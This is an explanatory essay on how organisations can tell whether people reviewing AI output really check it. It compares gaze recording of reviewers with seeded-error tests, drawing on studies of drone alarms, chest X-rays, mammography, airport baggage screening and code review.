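Experiments that don't rely on people's accounts of their own thinking are valuable here, and one of the best known is about memory. In *Eye Movements Do Not Reflect Retrieval Processes*, Anderson, Bothell and Douglass (2004) had participants learn facts that linked a person to a location, such as that a lawyer is in a library. Some persons and locations appeared in more facts than others. In general, the more facts people have learned about something, the longer they take to retrieve any one of them.

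Suppose someone has learned several facts about the lawyer but only one about the library. The other facts about the lawyer then slow retrieval of the one that links the lawyer to the library. If people look at whatever they are using to search their memory, they should spend the extra time looking at the word "lawyer".

People looked more often and for longer when a fact was harder to retrieve, but the extra time was no greater on the word responsible for the difficulty than on the other word. The order in which they looked at the two words also made no difference. A model in which the eyes move independently of the memory search fitted the gaze durations. According to that model, people look for longer because harder searches take longer.

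Total gaze time therefore gave some sign of the difficulty, but where people looked did not show what they were retrieving.

Memory for places works differently. When people remember objects they saw earlier, they tend to look towards where the objects were, even if the screen is blank. *Look Here, Eye Movements Play a Functional Role in Memory Retrieval*, published in 2014, tested whether this helps them remember. During recall, participants looked freely at a blank screen, kept their eyes on its centre, or looked inside a square placed either where the objects had been or somewhere else. Where they looked affected how well they remembered the objects' arrangement more than how well they remembered the objects' own features.

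The two experiments are consistent if the link between gaze and memory depends on what a person is trying to remember. A reviewer trying to recall where clause 14 was on the page might well look towards that spot, while one trying to recall what it said might look anywhere. So even among memory tasks, an analyst can't apply a rule from one task to another without testing it.

### Eye movements as part of thinking

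Supporters of embodied cognition reject the assumption, made in the argument so far, that thinking happens in the head and gaze is a sign of it. *Making sense of movement in embodied design for mathematics learning* (Abrahamson and Bakker, 2016) describes a family of views on which mind and body are not separate entities and "sensorimotor activity", meaning perceiving and moving taken together, "is intrinsic to learning, knowing, and reasoning". On this account, people perceive in order to act, and concepts grow out of patterns of perceiving and acting that they repeat. Eye movements are then part of thinking, rather than a way of collecting data for the brain to think about afterwards.

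An attentional anchor is a way of seeing a situation that allows someone to coordinate their movements in it. *Touchscreen Tablets* looked for such anchors in students who were using an app about proportion. Around the time the students first managed to move things on the screen correctly, their gaze kept returning to places that showed nothing noticeable, or nothing at all. These places kept a constant geometrical relation to the moving parts, as the midpoint between two moving objects would. The students looked at these places before they could put their strategy into words.

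On the embodied view, the students solved the problem by looking at the empty spot. An analyst who assumes that people think about whatever they are looking at would have discarded those fixations as errors or daydreaming. David's habit of looking off the sheet to hold on to a train of thought might likewise be part of his calculation.

Experience also changes where people need to look. Chumachenko, Shvarts and colleagues (2024) compared first-grade pupils with adults in *Eye movements in the development of geometric shape recognition*. The children looked directly at the parts of a figure, while the adults more often recognised figures without looking straight at them. When adults did fixate on a point, they might have been comparing a wide area around it with the shape they expected. A sparse gaze record could therefore come from an expert or from someone who hardly tried. This applies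 less to contracts, because people can't read small print far from the point of gaze, but an experienced buyer could still know which few clauses to look at.

*From Movement to Mathematics* (2025) takes the idea further. It uses recordings of teachers and learners wearing eye trackers at the same time, and proposes that the processes behind mathematical thinking can be spread across two people and the objects they use.

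The embodied view doesn't make gaze much easier to interpret. Even if eye movements are part of thinking, so that a recording captures some of the thinking itself, the analyst still has to find out what a given movement does in a given task. Participants in the tablet study also moved things by hand, which gave the researcher visible actions to connect with the gaze, but someone reading a contract provides far less evidence of this kind.

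### What an analyst would need

Research practice does not yet reflect these arguments. *Eye Tracking Technology in Mathematics Education Research* (2025), a literature review, found that a large share of studies still centre on the eye-mind hypothesis and that studies use inconsistent measures. It calls for more research on how eye movements relate to thought. Interpretation is also the first topic in the subtitle of *Introduction to eye tracking in mathematics education*, an overview by Schindler, Shvarts and Lilienthal (2025).

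On the task-by-task view, an analyst needs a mapping from gaze to thought that someone has tested on the task in question. One test is to change what people are thinking about while keeping the text the same. De Langis and Kang (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking*, did this with politeness. They told 20 readers that a set of short texts would all be polite, for example, but included a couple that were not. Other readers saw the same texts in sets where they matched the expected style. Because the words were identical, a difference in gaze between the groups was more likely to reflect attention to politeness than the length or rarity of the words.

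A similar test for contracts could give 100 reviewers the same summary and instruct only half of them to compare it with clause 14. Suppose that 45 of the 50 who compare the two look back and forth between them, and so do 20 of the other 50, perhaps while checking the names of the parties. Then 45 of the 65 people who show the pattern, or 69 per cent, were comparing the summary with the clause. These figures are invented, but a tested mapping would provide figures like them, which would hold only for that kind of document and a similar mix of reviewers.

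An analyst also needs a second source of evidence about what the person was thinking. *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets* (2026) combines eye tracking with thinking aloud, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. This means they don't have to recall their thoughts later, although talking may change how they read. The two sources may also conflict. Thomaneck and colleagues cite research on scientific argumentation in which people's words and fixations did not necessarily reflect the same thinking.

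The second source is most useful when it doesn't depend on the gaze record. An employee who watches a recording of their gaze moving to clause 14 will probably say they were checking the notice period. It would be better to close both documents and ask what notice period the contract gives before showing any recording.

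## The case for recording the gaze of people who review AI output

People who favour recording reviewers' gaze can accept most of the objections about what gaze means, because they can start by asking only whether the reviewer consulted the evidence at all. Answering that question requires no theory of what the reviewer was thinking. The tracker records during the review, so nobody has to remember it later. The record also doesn't depend on the reviewer's own account, and an employee who skipped a clause may well say, and even believe, that they checked the contract.

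Gaze can also reveal a bad habit before it does any damage. Suppose the AI system had got the notice period right and the employee approved the summary without opening the contract. Anyone judging by results would count this as a good review because the approval was correct. The same habit would let a 30-day error through the next time, and a company that waits for results would not learn about the habit until a silent defect had cost it money.

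### Verifying drone alarms

*RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about people who monitor drones with an AI system's help. The system suggests alarms, and the person has little time to decide how to respond. The paper defines appropriate reliance as a good trade-off between deciding fast and verifying the suggestions. By that definition, people rely too much on the system if they act on alarms without verifying them, even if the alarms turn out to be genuine, and too little if they keep verifying when they need to act.

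Wu and colleagues first recorded eye movements during the monitoring task and used them to build a model of reliance. Gaze patterns associated with verifying alarms distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, and influenced how well people did the task. In a second user study, the model reliably detected over-reliance and under-reliance while people were still working. The researchers suggest using the model to trigger messages to the user. A reminder to look at clause 14 would then reach the purchasing employee before they clicked "approve", when it could still prevent the loss.

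Other work suggests that gaze on the suggestion itself is informative. In a spatial reasoning task, people who spent a larger share of their time looking at an AI system's suggestion agreed with it more often.

An alarm, like the contract summary, is a statement by an AI system that a person can compare with something else on the screen, but the tasks are otherwise quite different. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard from the same research group that shows four drones with eight icons each, for information such as battery level, speed and whether the rotors are working. Someone verifying a rotor alarm on such a dashboard knows where to look and can find the answer in one look.

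Klößner and colleagues built that directness into a computer simulation of a person using the dashboard. Whenever the simulated person looks at an icon, the program updates that person's belief to match it:

*s*<sub>usr</sub> ← *s*<sub>att</sub>

Here *s*<sub>att</sub> is the value on the icon and *s*<sub>usr</sub> is what the person believes the value to be. This is close to the strictest form of the eye-mind hypothesis, and it's a reasonable simplification for a rotor that is either on or off. Applied to the contract, it would mean that everyone who glances at clause 14 knows the notice period is 90 days.

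The two tasks also differ in time pressure. Someone who spends too long on one drone may miss a failure in another, whereas a purchasing employee can usually spare five minutes for the contract, so their company has more reason to worry about over-reliance. *RelEYEance* is good evidence that gaze can reveal a failure to verify when verifying means looking at a known place, but weaker evidence about documents, where a reviewer has to find the passage, read it and remember what the summary said.

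### Checking X-rays against an AI recommendation

Reading a chest X-ray with AI advice is closer to the contract example, because the reader compares a conclusion with the original evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 X-rays to each of 56 medical students and doctors and asked them to decide whether there was fluid around the lungs. Each image came with a recommendation presented as coming from an AI system. The recommendation was right for 18 images and wrong for six, and the researchers didn't tell participants how often it would be wrong.

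Half the participants could click to open an evidence card, which named a region of the image to check and described what to look for there, but gave no diagnosis of its own. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and the analysis needed only large areas of interest, such as the whole X-ray and the panel with the recommendation.

When the recommendation was wrong, participants with the card moved their gaze between the recommendation and the image 8.52 times on average and looked at the image for 5.12 seconds, compared with 6.04 times and 4.26 seconds for participants without the card. Both groups switched more often for wrong recommendations than for right ones. They may have sensed a problem, but each image always came with the same recommendation, so the images with wrong recommendations may just have been harder to read.

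Some participants also read background texts stressing that a mistake could delay a patient's treatment. The texts made no detectable difference to how often people switched or how long they looked at the image. Han and colleagues did not check whether the texts made anyone feel that more was at stake, but the result gives little reason to think that a company could get contracts checked by adding a warning.

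Participants without a card adopted wrong recommendations without checking in 37.5 per cent of cases (63 of 168), compared with 31.0 per cent (52 of 168) for those with one. Each group had 28 people, and each person received six wrong recommendations. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (*p* = 0.31). "Checking" here means clicking to zoom into the image or open the card, so someone who studied the X-ray carefully without clicking counts as not having checked.

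Participants without the card rejected 86 of the 168 wrong recommendations, 57 of them without clicking on anything. In most of those 57 cases, they had presumably looked at the image and seen something that didn't fit. A log of clicks would count all 57 as unchecked, which is perhaps the study's best argument for recording gaze.

Whether the extra looking helped is less clear. Participants rejected 51.2 per cent of the wrong recommendations without the card and 56.5 per cent with it, and Han and colleagues don't treat the difference as an improvement in diagnosis. Random guessing would have rejected half. Some of the "wrong" recommendations may have been right, because the researchers judged them against the labels in a public collection of X-rays rather than a new clinical diagnosis. Even so, participants accepted many wrong recommendations in a task where they typically looked at the evidence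 for four or five seconds.

The X-ray was also on the screen from the start, and nobody could answer the question sensibly without looking at it. A contract, by contrast, is usually in a separate file that the employee may never open.

### Switching back and forth as a sign of doubt

Han and colleagues warn that people may switch more because they are uncertain or because the interface demands it. An experiment on AI-generated images supports the point about uncertainty. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose between two images generated from the same written description. Developers train AI models on choices like these and usually learn only which image the person picked. Each participant made 60 choices, taking about 11 seconds each, and rated their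 confidence after every one.

In the last second before deciding, people's gaze moved towards the image they were about to choose, and in about 80 per cent of cases they were looking at it when they pressed the key. A statistical model that used dwell times, numbers of fixations and similar measures predicted the choice correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The location of the last fixation alone predicted it correctly 76 per cent of the time.

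The results on confidence are more relevant to a company, which already knows from the click whether its employee approved the summary. Participants switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The researchers could classify a decision as confident or uncertain with 66.1 per cent accuracy from the number of switches, compared with 58.1 per cent from response time alone and 55.0 per cent from always guessing "uncertain".

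Gaze data therefore added a little information beyond response time. Papadopoulos and colleagues also calculated that switches would rank a randomly chosen confident decision above a randomly chosen uncertain one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for response time. All the gaze measures combined did worse than switches alone.

These participants were stating a preference, so they had no error to catch, whereas someone reviewing a contract can be confident and wrong. But if people may look back and forth often when they are unsure as well as when they are checking, a company can't simply reward the employees who do it most.

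### What a timestamp already shows

Most approval software can record when someone opened a document and when they approved it. An employee who approves a 600-word AI-written report 12 seconds after opening it would have had to read 3,000 words a minute to finish it.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, which is slower than many popular and scientific estimates. At this speed, the employee would need two and a half minutes to read the report and would get through about 48 words in 12 seconds.

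Some people read faster than average, but not nearly fast enough to have read this report. According to *Does reading speed matter?*, most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, and the fastest speed at which researchers have confirmed comprehension is no more than about 800. They measured that speed in a laboratory, showing the words one after another in the same place so that readers didn't have to move their eyes. Even at 800 words a minute, the report would take 45 seconds to read. Brysbaert also found no evidence that people have different "gears" for reading, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. The employee may have scanned the report for something in particular, but the company can tell without an eye tracker that they cannot have read it all.

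A timestamp is much less informative when the time is long enough to have read the output. An employee who spends four minutes on the contract summary may have read it in one minute and spent the other three reading the contract or talking on the phone. A log of which pages were on the screen would settle some of these cases. If the page with clause 14 never appeared, the employee did not check the clause on screen.

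Gaze data adds to the log only when the right page is open. The log might show that the page with clause 14 was on the screen for 40 seconds, but the employee could have spent that time checking the notice period in that clause, reading the clause above it or looking out of the window. An eye tracker can help tell these cases apart.

### GAZEAIDE and the line visit

Programmers increasingly review code that AI systems have written. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a research prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the displayed code they look at and which they don't. The researchers work at JetBrains, a company that makes programming software.

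GAZEAIDE records gaze as line visits, which are periods during which the software attributes a person's gaze to one displayed line. It stores the timing of each visit, the line's text and, where available, the version of the document, so researchers can replay what the programmer saw even after the file has changed. A company with many drafts of the same contract would need something similar, because a record that a reviewer looked at clause 14 in last month's draft is not evidence that they looked at it in the current one.

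Albarazi and colleagues say that visits "estimate exposure, not fixations or understanding". The software smooths the webcam's estimates before assigning them to lines, and the researchers have not yet evaluated how accurately it assigns them during natural reading. They have also not published results from participants, so GAZEAIDE shows what someone could record but not yet whether recording it improves a review.

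The tool can also tint lines the programmer has already looked at, and programmers can add their own review marks. Before approving the summary, an employee with a similar display could see that clause 14 was still untinted. I think the record should be used to remind reviewers rather than to monitor them, because they are the ones who benefit from it.

### A coverage rule for the contract

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of radiologists, measured how AI prompts changed the proportion of the lung area that the radiologists' gaze covered. A company could write a rule that similarly measures how much of a contract summary a reviewer's gaze covers.

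Suppose each of the summary's 20 lines has 12 words. Trackers often confuse neighbouring lines, so the company divides the summary into ten blocks of two lines, or 24 words each. It then has to decide how long a reviewer must look at a block for it to count as covered. GAZEAIDE uses a minimum of 200 milliseconds to select most of the passages it sends to an AI assistant, but that is about one fixation. Reading 24 words takes six seconds at Brysbaert's average speed, and 1.8 seconds even at 800 words a minute. The company sets its minimum at 1.5 seconds, slightly below 1.8 because dwell time excludes saccades.

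For clause 14 it asks for only half a second, since a reviewer who knows what to look for may need just the number. The software sends an approval or correction back for another look unless the reviewer covered at least nine of the ten blocks and also reached the minimum on clause 14. Here is how four imaginary reviewers would fare:

| Reviewer | Blocks of the summary covered | Dwell time on clause 14 | Decision | Result of the rule |
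|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 10 of 10 | 0 seconds | Approved 30 days | Sent back |
| Beth | 10 of 10 | 2.1 seconds | Approved 30 days | Accepted |
| Carol | 4 of 10 | 2.4 seconds | Corrected to 90 days | Sent back |
| Dan | 10 of 10 | 0 seconds | Corrected to 90 days | Sent back |

Amir read the summary but never looked at the contract, so the rule catches the failure it is meant to catch. Beth read "90 days" in clause 14, but by then she had forgotten the summary's figure. Carol skipped most of the summary and went straight to the numbers. Dan had negotiated the contract and remembered the notice period.

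The company could drop the requirement to cover the summary and keep the more useful requirement to look at the source. Carol would then pass, and the rule would still catch Amir. Coverage of the summary mainly identifies people who approve without reading, and a timestamp already exposes the worst of them.

That requirement is harder to write in practice, because nobody knows beforehand that the notice period is the figure to worry about. The company would have to link every claim in the summary to the clause behind it and require the reviewer to look at each clause. An AI system could supply the links, much as the evidence cards pointed to regions of the X-rays. But if a link pointed to the wrong clause, the reviewer would look in the wrong place and still satisfy the rule.

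### Why a missing look is better evidence than a recorded one

The company can learn much more from Amir's zero than from Beth's 2.1 seconds. Reviewers who never look at the clause can't notice, understand or judge what it says, unless they already know the contract or have another copy. Those who do look can still fail at any of these steps.

Small chances of failure at those three steps add up. If nine in ten reviewers who look at the clause get through each step, 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the right judgement. If eight in ten do, the figure is 51 per cent. These rates are invented. Changing the required dwell time would not remove the problem, because Beth could have looked at clause 14 for ten seconds and still misremembered the summary.

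Even the strong half of the evidence depends on a working tracker. Han and colleagues excluded 59 of 1,343 trials (about 4%) from their gaze analysis for reasons such as missing gaze data or a recording that couldn't be matched to the screen. Losses could well be greater outside a laboratory. A gap in the recording while clause 14 is on the screen can also produce a dwell time of zero, even though Amir may have read the clause during the gap. The company should therefore count a zero against a reviewer only if the tracker recorded their eyes elsewhere for the whole time the clause was on the screen.

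## The case for judging reviewers by the errors they catch

The coverage rule accepted Beth's wrong approval and sent back Carol's and Dan's corrections. Judging the reviews by their results would reverse all three decisions, regardless of where the reviewers had looked.

In ordinary work, however, nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. The reviewers can't supply one, since people can be highly confident while missing silent defects, as programmers often were in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Gaube and colleagues say that effective oversight requires some means of evaluating it. The most direct means is to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes that an organisation deliberately puts into the material to see whether reviewers find them.

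### How a seeded-error test works

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing people who work with AI advice in this way. They compare the method to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In the purchasing department, a test could run as follows:

1. The company chooses realistic errors, such as a wrong notice period or a missing exception. They should be subtle enough to get past a careless reader and serious enough to matter.
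2. It mixes the altered summaries into the normal queue without saying which they are.
3. It records how many altered summaries each reviewer corrects and how many sound ones the reviewer wrongly rejects.
4. It tells reviewers soon afterwards what they caught and what they missed.
5. It replaces every altered summary with the correct version before anyone can act on it.

Hunter and colleagues want a risk assessment before any testing begins. An unannounced test during real work shows how people normally behave, but the organisers must be able to stop it before it does harm. For nuclear command and control, the researchers would allow tests only in a dedicated training environment. Testing with contract summaries is much safer because the approval software can hold back the altered ones.

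The choice of errors also depends on what the company wants to learn. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. By this definition, an employee is over-reliant if they approve a summary that gets a contract's notice period wrong when they would have found the right one without help. Missing a point of law that they would never have understood is not over-reliance, but it does mean they need a lawyer's help.

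Step 3 counts false alarms so that rejecting everything doesn't earn a perfect score. A standard measure called *d*′ ("d-prime") combines the two counts:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of seeded errors the reviewer catches, *F* is the share of sound summaries they reject, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors and rejects 10 per cent of the sound summaries, which gives a *d*′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A second reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors but rejects 40 per cent of the sound summaries, which gives 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. The second reviewer catches more errors but is worse at telling sound summaries from flawed ones.

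### Artificial bombs in airport X-rays

Airports have tested security officers this way for more than twenty years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent. Officers press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately tells them whether the item was artificial. If it was, they examine the bag again without it. The system also tells them when they miss an artificial item.

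Besides measuring performance, the artificial items give officers something to find. This matters because people are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, and real bombs almost never do. Reviewers of a good AI system have the same problem. If one summary in 500 is wrong, an employee could go for months without finding an error and stop expecting one.

False alarms are hard to count for cabin bags, because an officer who raises the alarm over a real bag may have found a real knife. They are easier to count in the system for checked luggage that Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Officers who screen checked luggage don't see the passengers, so the system can show them stored images of whole bags, half of them harmless. A company could likewise count reviewers' false alarms by including summaries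 it has already checked and knows to be correct.

The test is only useful if people who find artificial bombs also find real ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using four years of records from a European airport that covered 728 officers and about 1.2 million artificial threats. The airport also ran covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and officers found 79 per cent of the items in the 1,184 tests analysed. Officers who scored one standard deviation above average on the artificial images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item. That would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent, so the scores predict real performance only modestly. Officers also found a larger share of the artificial threats than of the real items, and a company should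 expect its reviewers' scores on seeded errors to overstate how well they catch real ones.

### Learning what the planted errors look like

Officers sometimes recognise artificial threats because the images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images. By their ratings, 34 per cent of such images contained a visual flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer who learns to spot these flaws could score well on artificial threats and still miss a real bomb.

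The effect seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other officers search the same images. Threats lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, officers at that airport would miss 12.8 per cent of the artificial threats instead of 11.7 per cent.

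Familiarity may be a bigger problem. Officers' scores rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from improved skill and how much from officers getting to know the images. The airport had replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. A company can use an AI system to write new errors for every test, but reviewers may still learn what kind to expect. If every seeded error is a wrong number, they will check the numbers and stop looking for missing exceptions.

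### Experts and deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) describes the best-known experiment with wrong AI suggestions. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

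Later experiments have applied the same idea to other material. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had one version with a sensible estimate and another with a deliberately wrong one, and each trainee saw only one version of each case. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings in the 2023 experiment and of correct decisions about what to do next in the 2026 experiment.

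| Experiment | Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early trainees | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced trainees | 90.7 | 89.3 |

These figures show that people can perform well when the AI system is right and badly when it is wrong, but not how often radiologists go wrong in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI system in the 2023 experiment was simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong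 ones.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether experience protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. Very experienced radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions in a 2023 experiment, but advanced trainees in a 2026 one hardly did worse. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* supports the 2026 result, though only nine people took part. When an AI system marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63 per cent without the system, while very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. Training in AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received erroneous suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received none.

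The kind of error used in a test also matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a student's work with a deliberately wrong grade and told them the grade came from either an AI system or a fellow teacher. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part. They corrected lenient grades about equally often in both groups but were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI system, so a test with only lenient grades would have missed the difference.

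### Attention checks for programmers

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) seeded errors in a tool that suggests the next line of code as a student types. The tool occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as one that decreased a counter instead of increasing it. Students passed this "attention check" if they rejected the line and failed if they accepted it. The 55 students in the analysis did not know about the checks beforehand.

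Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single press of the Tab key failed more checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Much of this correlation follows from the design. Students failed a check by accepting a bad suggestion, so a student who accepted everything would fail every check. Ignoring a bad suggestion counted as a pass even if the student had never read it, and students ignored about 36 suggestions each on average. The checks therefore measure willingness to accept suggestions at least as much as the ability to judge them.

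The tool also timed how long students waited before acting on a suggestion. Hutchison and colleagues call this dwell time, although it doesn't come from an eye tracker. Students who waited longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was only −0.26, which is borderline statistically significant with 55 students. Failing checks was also only weakly correlated with performance on the programming task (−0.17). A company that wants to know whether its employees write good code, or buy from good suppliers, would learn little from a test like this.

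### Asking reviewers for reasons

A caught error doesn't show how the reviewer found it. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish a trainee who reconsidered the case from one who was simply confident enough to dismiss the AI estimate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing a rating after seeing an AI system's output. Some had overlooked something the system pointed out, while others trusted the system more than themselves. Either reason could lead to the same change on the form.

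One remedy is to ask reviewers questions about the content. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) gave programmers four multiple-choice questions about each piece of code they had read, including what it does and what happens when it runs. The code stayed on the screen, but a limit of two to three minutes discouraged people from putting off the reading until the quiz. The company could ask Beth what notice period the summary gives and what clause 14 of the contract gives. She would probably spot her mistake while answering, which would help the company, but the test would no longer measure how she normally reviews.

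Questioning can test understanding in more depth. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an automated examiner questioned students for 16 minutes about code they had submitted. Their scores were unrelated to the code's quality but correlated with their results across their degree. Good work is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it understands it. The link with degree results is harder to interpret, since able students may be better at explaining any code, including code they have barely read.

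A written justification takes less time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreeing with an AI system as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the approvals. In the survey of programmers reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5 per cent of respondents described asking for something similar before they review AI-written code, such as a human's reasons for the change, an account of which parts AI wrote, or a clear human owner. However, a reviewer can write "checked against the contract, looks correct" in five seconds without having checked, and an AI system can produce a more convincing version.

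Bluffing is harder when the justification must name the evidence that would prove the output wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) includes such a step in a procedure for checking AI systems in science. The organisers put one known error into a verified reference, and the checker must find it by quoting the evidence and redoing the calculation. A purchasing employee could write, "The summary is wrong if clause 14 gives anything other than 30 days", and then quote the clause. Amir couldn't do that without opening the contract or getting the quotation from someone else, and a colleague could check his answer in seconds.

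Even a test that requires reasons covers only the skills its designers thought to include. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) objects that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings. Seeding errors into normal work answers part of this objection, because reviewers are then tested on their real task. But it still won't show whether an employee would ask why the company is buying from this supplier at all.

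### How many errors it takes to judge one person

If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, their long-run rate may still be higher or lower than 50 per cent, just as a fair coin often gives 8 or 13 heads in 20 tosses. A reviewer with a true rate of 27 per cent would catch 10 or more in only about one in 40 such tests, and one with a true rate of 73 per cent would catch 10 or fewer equally rarely. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 27 to 73 per cent, and the company can't tell whether the reviewer misses about a quarter of errors or nearly three-quarters. A colleague who catches 14 of 20 has an interval of about 46 to 88 per cent, so the company can't be confident that the colleague is better.

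For larger tests, the margin on either side is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share caught and *n* is the number of seeded errors. With *p* at one half, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 96 errors and a margin of 5 points takes 384. An employee who reviews ten summaries a day, with one in 50 altered, meets one seeded error a week. Reaching 96 would take about two years, by which time the employee may have improved or left.

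Airports can collect results much faster, but they often still have too few to score officers reliably. In the records that Buser and colleagues analysed, officers saw an average of 345 artificial threat images every six months. The researchers calculated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. They recommend a minimum of 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the officer, such as the retraining that European Union rules require at many airports. Reaching 0.7 took 125 images on average, and reaching 0.8 took 214. As scores rose and officers became harder to tell apart, the number needed for 0.8 climbed to 324, and 82 per cent of officers saw fewer than that in the final six months.

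A formula that fitted the airport data well gives the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

*r*<sub>new</sub> = *k* × *r*<sub>old</sub> / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*<sub>old</sub>)

If seeded errors in contracts behaved like artificial bombs, cutting a test from 125 errors to 20 would lower its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.27. Nearly three-quarters of the variation in reviewers' scores would then come from chance, including which reviewers happened to get the easier errors.

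A company can judge a whole department much sooner. Twenty reviewers with 20 seeded errors each provide 400 results, enough to estimate the department's catch rate to within about 5 percentage points, though the margin is somewhat wider if the reviewers differ greatly in skill. If one summary in 50 is altered, the test takes about 2 per cent of their reviewing time, plus the work of writing the errors and removing them afterwards.

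The test can also harm the people taking it. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees who could be tricked at any moment may become anxious, start rejecting sound advice, or switch to AI tools that the company doesn't monitor. They recommend discussing the results with everyone after each test and beginning with a simple warning for those who miss errors. With only 20 results per person, a company would have little justification for anything harsher.

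## Whether a person has noticed what the eyes fixated

Beth, the imaginary reviewer who looked at clause 14 and still approved the wrong notice period, had read the clause but forgotten the summary's figure. Her gaze record could have looked much the same if her mind had wandered and she had taken in nothing. Gaze is a reliable sign of thought only if such lapses are rare. Psychologists have found them in people reading novels, searching medical images and flying airliners.

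### Reading with the mind elsewhere

For *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (2010), Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler recorded what people's eyes do when they read without taking in the text. Four undergraduates read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* on a screen, in 12 to 15 sessions of about an hour each. They pressed a key whenever they noticed they had been thinking about something else. The computer also interrupted them every two to four minutes, and they reported whether their minds had been wandering at that moment.

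The students caught themselves in a lapse between 8 and 36 times while reading the novel. On average, they also admitted to a lapse at 9.3 per cent of the interruptions, with individual rates from about 4 to 15 per cent. The lapses reported at interruptions are more worrying for a reviewer, who won't know to reread a passage if they haven't noticed missing it. The students still answered 81 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the story correctly, when guessing would have given 25 per cent, so a good quiz score doesn't rule out regular lapses.

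Fixations tended to be longer during lapses of attention than during attentive reading, in some comparisons for as much as two minutes before the lapse was discovered. They also depended less on how long or rare the words were. In the last two and a half seconds before students noticed a lapse themselves, they fixated fewer words and looked away from the text more often. Their eye movements were more normal just before an interruption revealed a lapse, so lapses that readers don't notice may also be harder to detect in eye-tracking records.

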